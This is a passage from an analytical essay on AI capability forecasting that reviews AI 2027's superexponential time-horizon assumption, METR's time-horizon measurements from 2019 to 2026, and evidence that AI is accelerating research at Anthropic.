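They agreed that their original reasoning was underdeveloped, but after more thought they said they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. They also answered titotal's point that the date of the singularity doesn't depend on the starting horizon. They argued that if doublings get easier as tasks get longer, someone who lowers the starting horizon must also lengthen the first doubling. A system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would then need about 16 years for its next doubling and would be more than 160 years from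 an infinite horizon. This makes the curve coherent as a theory of difficulty, but it doesn't independently support the 10%.

The model's curve did not produce the 2027 in the scenario's title. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that the timelines forecast came late and mainly explained their reasoning. Moving the scenario to another year would have taken too much rewriting.

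### The doubling-difficulty setting

The group replaced this model in December 2025 with the AI Futures Model. Its first stage forecasts an Automated Coder, a system that could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The time horizon now depends on effective compute instead of calendar time, so it rises more slowly if companies run short of chips and faster if AI improves the software. Once coding is automated, the model tracks research taste instead.

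The doubling difficulty growth factor, $d$, controls the shape of the horizon trend. If the first doubling of the horizon requires effective compute to grow tenfold, for example, the second requires $d$ times as much growth on a logarithmic scale, the third $d^2$ times, and so on. With $d = 1$, every doubling requires the same growth and the horizon is a power of effective compute, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. With $d$ below 1, each doubling requires less growth than the last. The group's median for $d$ is 0.92, so the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 times the logarithmic growth that the first doubling required. The corresponding multiple under AI 2027's rule is ten.

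Kokotajlo reported that setting $d$ to 1, which keeps the doubling time constant, and changing nothing else moves his forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. If he also uses the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the forecast is 2030. The faster recent rate thus offsets four of the five years of delay, so his forecast depends nearly as much on which constant doubling time he assumes as on whether doubling times shrink.

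These figures depend on the horizon needed for an Automated Coder staying the same, but Kokotajlo doubts that it should. He was unsure whether the system would need a one-month horizon at 80% success or a 100-year one. A forecaster who believes horizons grow exponentially has reason to choose a low figure, since on that view the horizon stays finite even for a system that can replace every programmer.

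He also thinks the recent speed-up probably isn't the start of the predicted acceleration. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at about the same time, although the theory predicts acceleration only for time horizons. Developers had also begun to scale up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. They started from a small base and can't keep expanding it so fast once it takes up most of their training compute. AI 2027's lead author and Hilton largely agree about the evidence from the data.

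With Lifland's central settings, the new model puts the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the superexponential version of the old model. About two of those years come from assuming less help from AI before coding is automated. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for experiment compute, and revised settings add roughly a year each. The group sharply reduced the early help from AI, one of the old model's two sources of acceleration, but kept the other, the superexponential curve.

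### Forecasts in 2026

The group's forecasts moved earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026). Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

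By August, the group was looking beyond time horizons, partly because of the dispute over superexponential growth. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They preferred uplift because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide.

Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, with the 1 subtracted so that no help counts as zero. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the level for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This calculation keeps the doubling time constant, but it relies heavily on employees' impressions of how much AI helps them.

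All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He found this somewhat encouraging, but he chose the settings for each method himself, so the methods are not independent tests. After other adjustments, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

The same update estimated that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, had put it at about 65% in February and later raised this to 75%. These averages combine very different measures and compare speeds, so they can't show whether the scenario's curve had the right shape.

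The forecasts moved much further on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher, a system that makes human AI researchers obsolete, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's estimate for Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

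The new date doesn't depend on further acceleration. When Lifland and colleagues extrapolated research taste in a straight line at its recent pace, they got July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty about the settings. When they kept only the simulations of the full model that matched the 1.7-fold effect, the median was February 2027, partly because those simulations include further automation and partly because they start from better research taste. So the forecast for a superhuman AI researcher now depends mainly on whether the current pace is real and will last another year, and the old dispute about whether doubling times are shrinking matters less.

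It matters more for the next step, in which the model has automated AI researchers rapidly producing systems that surpass experts in every field. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's estimate provides no evidence about this step. Progress there may depend on collecting data outside AI research, in fields where experience is slow to gather and success is hard to judge. He also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If so, the feedback loop is weaker than the 1.7-fold figure suggests, and automated researchers would still have to wait for chips.

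## What AI capability measurements show, 2019 to 2026

METR's time horizons are the main data in the dispute over superexponential AI progress. The series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, and its estimated doubling time fell from about 7 months in March 2025 to about 4 in January 2026 and 3.6 in November 2026. But METR enlarged its set of tasks between one estimate and the next, and the 7-month figure covers six years of models while the 4-month figure covers only three. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the shrinking doubling times that AI 2027 assumed.

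### From task results to a time horizon

The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR pays skilled people to do each task, times them, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks had no usable human time, so METR used an expert's estimate instead.

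Each AI system then attempts every task, typically six to eight times, and a program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, $h/4^{1/\beta}$. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as reported at the time in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8, which would give GPT-5 about a 13% chance of success on tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon.

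A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. METR reports that on tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people timed on these tasks were also new to the material, so two hours is how long a new hire or a freelancer would need, rather than someone who already knows the code.

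To get error ranges, METR repeatedly redraws its tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve, which shows how much an estimate might change with a different selection of similar tasks. Finally, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't build in exponential growth.

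### One series, several doubling times

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods, using both its original suite and the enlarged one. Ranges are in brackets where METR gave them.

| Models released | Original suite, 170 tasks | Enlarged suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 on | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 on | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

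On the enlarged suite, the doubling time can be more than six months or less than three, depending on the starting year. The fall in the headline figure from 7 months to 4 therefore doesn't mean that the trend changed between March 2025 and January 2026. METR's January estimate for the whole period was still about six and a half months. Growth had been faster since 2023 than before, but a single average for those years can't show whether it was still speeding up.

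The new tasks account for another part of the change. They shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by a fifth, even though the two columns cover mostly the same models. The estimates fell by 57% and 35% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and considers the new suite better overall.

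Estimates for a single year vary even more. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about three months for 2024 models in their first data and 143 days in a later comparison. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. Pairing the slowest estimate for one year with the fastest for the next can make growth appear to accelerate dramatically.

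*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, introduced a suite with much longer tasks. The doubling time was now about 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

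November's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than January's 131 days for models since 2023, but within the error range. It is longer than January's 89 days for models since 2024. The new tasks could explain a difference of this size in either direction. The November figure is therefore good evidence that the fast pace continued through most of 2026, but not that doubling times kept shrinking.

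### A pause and two twelvefold gains

The individual horizons show more than the fitted lines. These are METR's estimates on the 228-task suite:

| System | Released | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3–10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
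| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The horizon hardly grew in the fourteen months after GPT-4. It then rose twelvefold in a little over nine months, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and twelvefold again in the eleven and a half months to Opus 4.6. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the second twelvefold gain would have taken between six and seven months. The doubling times in the earlier table differ so much partly because windows that begin in 2023 include the pause and windows that begin in 2024 leave most of it out.

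The rise from 5 minutes to an hour also included part of the range between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. It still reflected a large gain in ability, because METR's estimates closely track underlying ability. Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability, rescaled to fit METR's chart, match METR's estimates with an $R^2$ of 0.996. Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons differ from METR's mostly for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases by more than METR's error range.

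METR's chart therefore measures ability better than it measures the task lengths on its axis. If so, the two twelvefold gains were similar improvements in ability, and the later one took slightly longer. The range for Opus 4.6 is far too wide to prove a slowdown, but these points don't suggest a steadily rising growth rate.

### The case for a break at reasoning models

METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and found that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. The comparison did not log-transform time, and the hyperbola is only one of many superexponential curves. A later reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that several curves with very different forecasts fitted about equally well.

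Epoch AI's April 2026 study used three measures of capability besides METR's horizons: its own general index, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The eight candidate curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola. Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizons, a straight line on that measure means exponential growth.

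On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted later results better than a single straight line since 2023. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. For each measure taken alone, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI didn't settle on a precise growth rate.

The higher starting level matters for the doubling times above because a one-off jump makes a fitted line steeper even if the growth rate doesn't change. Suppose horizons double every 5 months both before and after reasoning models arrive, and their arrival adds a single fourfold gain halfway through a two-year window. A straight line fitted to that window will give a doubling time of 3.1 months. With two more years of data at the same pace, the estimate will lengthen to about 4 months. A jump alone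 can't explain Epoch AI's result, since the line for reasoning models was also steeper, but it could explain why windows that start just before the change give such short doubling times.

"Reasoning" is also an imprecise name for the cause. Within a few months, developers began to train models to work through problems step by step, used much more reinforcement learning, and let models use more computation for each answer. The data can't separate the effects of these changes, which differ in how long they can keep producing gains. Learning to reason before answering is a one-time change, while spending on reinforcement learning can keep growing, if more slowly.

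Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't concentrated on in recent training. The three measures that did speed up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. This pattern fits the reasoning explanation well, and it would also mean that the acceleration is narrower than a general index suggests. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which might be too little to reveal a real break.

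Taken at face value, the best fit is a piecewise exponential with a jump at the breakpoint. It supports Hilton's view that the pace changed when reasoning models arrived, but doesn't particularly support the idea that doubling times keep getting shorter. A forecaster who accepts this fit should still extrapolate the faster line, at least for a while, and allow for another break.

### A sigmoid that the next models overtook

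Ge and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from reasoning models. In February 2026 they fitted an S-curve, with an inflection point at 6 June 2025, to METR's original series up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve because it has an extra parameter and was fitted to the horizons in minutes, whereas METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledged both problems.

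An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, which in this case was early June 2025. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released that April, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, so the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes in early June, with a ceiling of only about 3 hours 20 minutes. In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR had already published an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, but its range went down to 110 minutes, so it didn't refute the curve by itself. The estimate for Opus 4.6, published two weeks after the paper, did refute it, since even the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling.

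Ge and colleagues' main model multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's base abilities and one for what reasoning adds. The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The combined projection stayed close to METR's 7-month doubling trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. That trend put the time horizon at about 5 or 6 hours in July 2026. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February, and by November the best systems had reached about a working week.

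The model's predictions were too low even before the date when it was supposed to diverge from the exponential, and so were those of the exponential with a 7-month doubling time. This failure is strong evidence against those particular ceilings but much weaker evidence against an eventual plateau, because someone can always refit an S-curve with a higher ceiling. METR cites uncertainty about the ceiling as a reason for not fitting an S-curve.

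### Where the measurements are weakest

Half of the dispute concerns the newest points, which METR's tasks measure least reliably. The enlarged suite of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed only five of them under timed conditions. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. When METR compared such estimates with the times people later took, 80% were within a factor of four.

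A few tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that difference comes from a few long research-engineering problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor, including one where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. But with the lower estimate, the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 is 4 months instead of 3.2.

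METR also found that, until March 2026, its own fitting procedure had made the success curves slightly too shallow. This raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models by up to a quarter and affected earlier ones less. An error that grows with a model's ability makes the trend look too steep at the end of a series, where forecasters look for acceleration.

Estimates of the doubling time are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, including those for tasks that nobody finished. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

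The analyst couldn't test for one possible bias that would make METR's trend line too shallow. METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who would finish them faster. Suppose the one-hour labels are right, but tasks labelled ten hours would take an average expert twenty. Then an apparent tenfold gain is really a twentyfold gain, and a measured doubling time of 4 months should be 3.1 months.

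All of these corrections assume that the logarithm of human time is the right scale. Lewis's essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has equal-sized units like degrees Celsius. A small step in a benchmark score might be a large step in capability, or the reverse. On this view, METR's series can support a claim about time horizons but can't show whether AI capability in general is accelerating. This objection to the broader claim is sound, but a forecaster who wants to know when AI will complete month-long software projects doesn't need the broader claim, as long as METR's tasks resemble those projects.

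Extrapolated time horizons may not closely match those seen in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data OpenAI and Google had published on the outcomes of their own staff's work with AI. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario was more than 110 times too high on the same comparison.

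A fixed gap between test tasks and real work would delay every milestone without changing the doubling time. If the doubling time is 4 months, a 33-fold gap would cause a delay of about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That evidence covers only four months, and companies tend to give AI harder work as it improves. But slower growth outside well-specified tasks would match the WeirdML result, and METR's November update also suggests it. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

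### Scoring the forecasts of early 2025

By late 2026 there were enough new measurements to check the rules that forecasters proposed in 2025. In the table, each rule starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, which was the record when AI 2027 came out. Hilton's rule extrapolates from a period of past data as long as the forecast. For one year ahead it uses the 143-day doubling time of 2024 models, and for 21 months ahead it uses the six-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues first found for models from 2023 and 2024.

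| Rule | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 7 months | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| Hilton's rule | 5 hours | 11 hours |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 6 hours | 25 hours |
| First doubling 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 7 hours | 61 hours |
| Measured | 12 hours (5.3–66) | About 40 hours |

The 7-month line was the least accurate forecast in the table, too low by a factor of four in February and five in November. The longer record behind it did not help, because the pace had changed. The main practical lesson of the period is that insisting on the long-run trend led to larger errors than accepting the recent speed-up.

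Hilton's rule predicted better than the 7-month line, but his expectation that the faster pace would partly fade has so far been wrong. Over the 21 months, the horizon doubled about every 3.9 months rather than every six. His one-year forecast was too low by a factor of slightly more than two, which is within the uncertainty about Opus 4.6. His longer forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four because it used older data, which was meant to make it safer. He did ask for wide error bars on the slope, and his case for constant growth doesn't depend on which constant rate is right.

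The measurements can't yet distinguish AI 2027's rule, that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, from a constant 4.5-month doubling time. On a logarithmic scale, 40 hours is almost exactly midway between the constant rate's forecast of 25 hours and the 10% rule's forecast of 61, so small changes in the comparison determine which fits better. If the systems METR reported on in November were two months old by then, the forecasts for their release date are 19 hours at the constant rate and 37 under the 10% rule, which fits better. If the forecasts instead start from o3, which had a two-hour horizon and came out two months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they are 38 and 76 hours, and the constant rate fits better.

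The timing of the gains within the 21 months slightly favors a constant growth rate, although the endpoints alone don't. With METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 3.2 months up to February 2026 and every 5.5 months after that. If doubling times had been shrinking, the later doublings should have been faster. But METR's most direct correction for noisy task lengths lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate to about 7.6 hours and leaves models before Opus 4.5 almost unchanged. With that figure, each doubling took about 4 months in both periods. The comparison joins two different suites, so it can't rule out a mild acceleration.

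AI 2027 forecast the 80% horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes. By February 2026, a constant 4.5-month doubling time gives 87 minutes and the 10% rule gives 102. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, though METR found that other reasonable success curves could double it, so here too the two rules are too close to tell apart. The line on AI 2027's own chart was steeper than either, and a commenter on tdo's page read it as 4 hours by the end of 2025. Writing just after GPT-5 came out at 25 minutes, the commenter doubted that any model would reach 4 hours that year. The doubt was justified, since even twice Opus 4.6's 70 minutes is well short of 4 hours.

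Forecasters went on underestimating the 50% horizon after the faster pace was known. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a record of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The old trend implied a little under 20. By March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) called those forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. November's horizon of about 40 hours is at her 80th percentile, which makes it a mild surprise. A constant 4-month doubling from Opus 4.5's five hours would have given almost exactly that figure.

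### Did mathematics horizons grow superexponentially?

Hilton had doubts about his own argument because horizons in mathematics appeared to grow faster than exponentially, though he was still waiting for a careful study to confirm this.

The tenfold yearly growth that Brown described is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same constant pace that METR reported for its own tasks in November, so it is exponential rather than superexponential. At that pace, about 100 minutes in 2025 becomes about 17 hours in 2026. The reason to suspect faster growth is that AI then solved a Millennium Prize Problem, which mathematicians had worked on for far longer than 17 hours.

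METR's success curve helps show whether a few spectacular results are evidence of faster-than-exponential growth. A system with a 17-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.6, roughly the value for Opus 4.6, would solve about 1.6% of problems a thousand times as long as its horizon, each of which would take one person more than eight years. If researchers gave it several hundred such problems, they could announce a handful of solutions while the system's horizon stayed on the exponential trend. For a problem that would take a thousand working years, the chance falls to about 1 in 1,100. A solution to a Millennium Prize Problem is therefore harder to attribute to luck, unless success falls more slowly with problem length in mathematics than in software.

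A proper test would need a list of problems chosen before any AI system had tried them, and it would have to count the failures. It would also need human completion times, which METR's method can't supply for open problems because nobody has solved them. Researchers could instead use theorems that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, and ask how long the work took. They would then have to run AI systems from several years on the same list. If the doubling time fell each year by more than the errors could explain, Hilton would have the evidence he asked for, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers. A list of famous proofs can show how far AI has come, but without the failures and the older systems' results it can't show whether progress was exponential or faster.

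## Whether AI is now speeding up its own development

A trend line that has become steeper may stay at its new slope, and finding out takes years of new data. Knowing why it steepened can settle the question sooner. If progress sped up because developers adopted a new training method, the effect stops growing once they have all adopted it. If it sped up because AI systems help with the research, better systems should help more, so there is reason to expect the slope to keep rising. Good evidence that AI is speeding up research would therefore support the superexponential case more than several more high points on a chart.

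### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but didn't ask to try them.

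METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. A straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so doubling the slope halves the doubling time. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

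The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. Most of the METR team still concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They relied partly on evidence they couldn't publish, and said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

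METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. So far AI mostly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI systems can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life".

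Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace soon. The redacted evidence isn't conclusive, though. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own staff disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. The 80% is a judgement by well-informed people, so it is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess but much weaker than a measurement.

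Anthropic's own figures show a similar pace. In its public risk report in August, the company wrote that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. These figures all come from Anthropic's data, so they aren't an independent check.

### One speed-up per company

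The best published objection comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who accepts that Anthropic has sped up but disputes the cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, compares the records of individual developers on Epoch AI's public index. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and has been steady since. Anthropic's slope didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025 and has also been steady since.

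Hardly anyone attributes OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, because the AI agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic's speed-up looks much the same, so it may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a year later. If AI assistance had then doubled the rate again, the best models in the industry should by now be improving four times as fast as in early 2024, but each company's rate has doubled only once. This explanation also fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, because the earlier period in that comparison already includes much of OpenAI's speed-up.

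METR could answer that it gives other causes a large role in late 2025 and AI the main role only by October 2026. For that to produce a roughly straight line, AI's contribution would have to have grown about as fast as the other causes faded, which is possible but a little convenient. The redactions are most frustrating here. A commentator, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, quotes one Anthropic researcher's view of the cause as it appears in METR's published text: "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]".

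Part of the gain could also be a jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models that scored well above its previous line, Opus. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Mythos with no change in the underlying rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the steeper line. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. This also fit quite well, and the new slope was 1.63 times the old one. A jump accounts for some of the apparent doubling, but a substantial acceleration remains.

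### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI did double Anthropic's pace, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out how much faster in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

She starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by gains in algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Training compute did not grow any faster, so better algorithms must supply all of the extra growth. If algorithms supplied a share $s$ of the old growth, and overall progress is now $v$ times as fast, algorithmic progress must be

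$$m = 1 + \frac{v-1}{s}$$

times as fast. For a doubled pace, this gives 2.5 if algorithms supplied two thirds of the old growth and 3 if they supplied half, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3, since neither the speed-up nor AI's share of it is certain.

Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output rises only with the square root of labour. Speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2 to 3 then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

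Finally, because ideas get harder to find, keeping up the higher pace for several months takes more labour than reaching it did. Cotra's rough estimate for October is a tenfold speed-up of labour, though she considers substantially more or less plausible. She means that it would be as if each researcher worked ten times as fast, which is a bigger gain than a team ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* counts AI as a fourfold speed-up if a company would do equally well with no AI but with staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Its author thought even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely for Anthropic's AI systems.

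The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to METR's central estimate and to the figures METR said wouldn't surprise it. The last column attributes only 80% of the speed-up to AI.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Labour speed-up if AI caused all of it | Labour speed-up if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 to 2.6 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
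| 2 times | 6 to 9 | 5 to 7 |
| 3 times | 16 to 25 | 12 to 18 |

The calculation also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute, and Tadepalli suspects that extra chips for experiments explain much of the acceleration. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, the labour speed-up needed to double the pace would halve, to between 3 and 4.5.

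Cotra finds some support in informal polls, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Staff answered by adding emoji to a message, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already said that a staff survey told it little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find such effects hard to judge. Counting output is no more reliable than asking staff. Anthropic's engineers produced 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The match between ten and twelve is therefore weak confirmation, and a factor of roughly three to ten is compatible with everything METR published.

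### What compounding would require

Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers more and those researchers improving the models even faster. Her "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

A simple version shows why the dates are so close. Suppose the pace doubles each time the models advance as much as they did over the past year, which was two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The pace would then double in about nine months, double again about four months later, and become infinite 17 months from the start. The pace in this version follows a hyperbola, and the only evidence for that curve is a single doubling, part of which had other causes.

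Cotra's point that ideas get harder to find is a reason to doubt it. Suppose that before AI helped much, Anthropic's research staff and experiment compute both doubled every year. In her model, research effort also doubled every year, which was just enough to keep algorithms improving at a steady rate. To keep them improving 2.5 times as fast, research effort would have to grow $2^{2.5}$-fold, or nearly sixfold, every year. If staff and compute keep growing at their old rates, the AI speed-up of labour has to grow eightfold a year to make up the difference. A tenfold speed-up today would need to become eightyfold by next October just to hold the doubled pace.

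If the speed-up instead stayed at ten, the overall pace would fall from 2 times the old rate to about 1.3 times within a year. The exact numbers depend on the assumed growth of staff and chips, but the pace would fall in any version of the model. Even the seemingly cautious forecast of a new constant rate therefore requires AI to become much more useful to researchers every year, and continued acceleration requires its usefulness to grow faster still.

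An eightfold yearly increase isn't absurd, since Cotra estimates that something like it has just happened. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis. Money may be a limit. dprkay reads OpenAI's published chart as showing that AI use by its users at the 90th percentile doubled in five weeks of summer 2026, to $7,500 a day. Even if the true cost is a tenth of the list price, that use could double only a few more times. The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning is probably also too high to double again.

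### Where the loop could be weak

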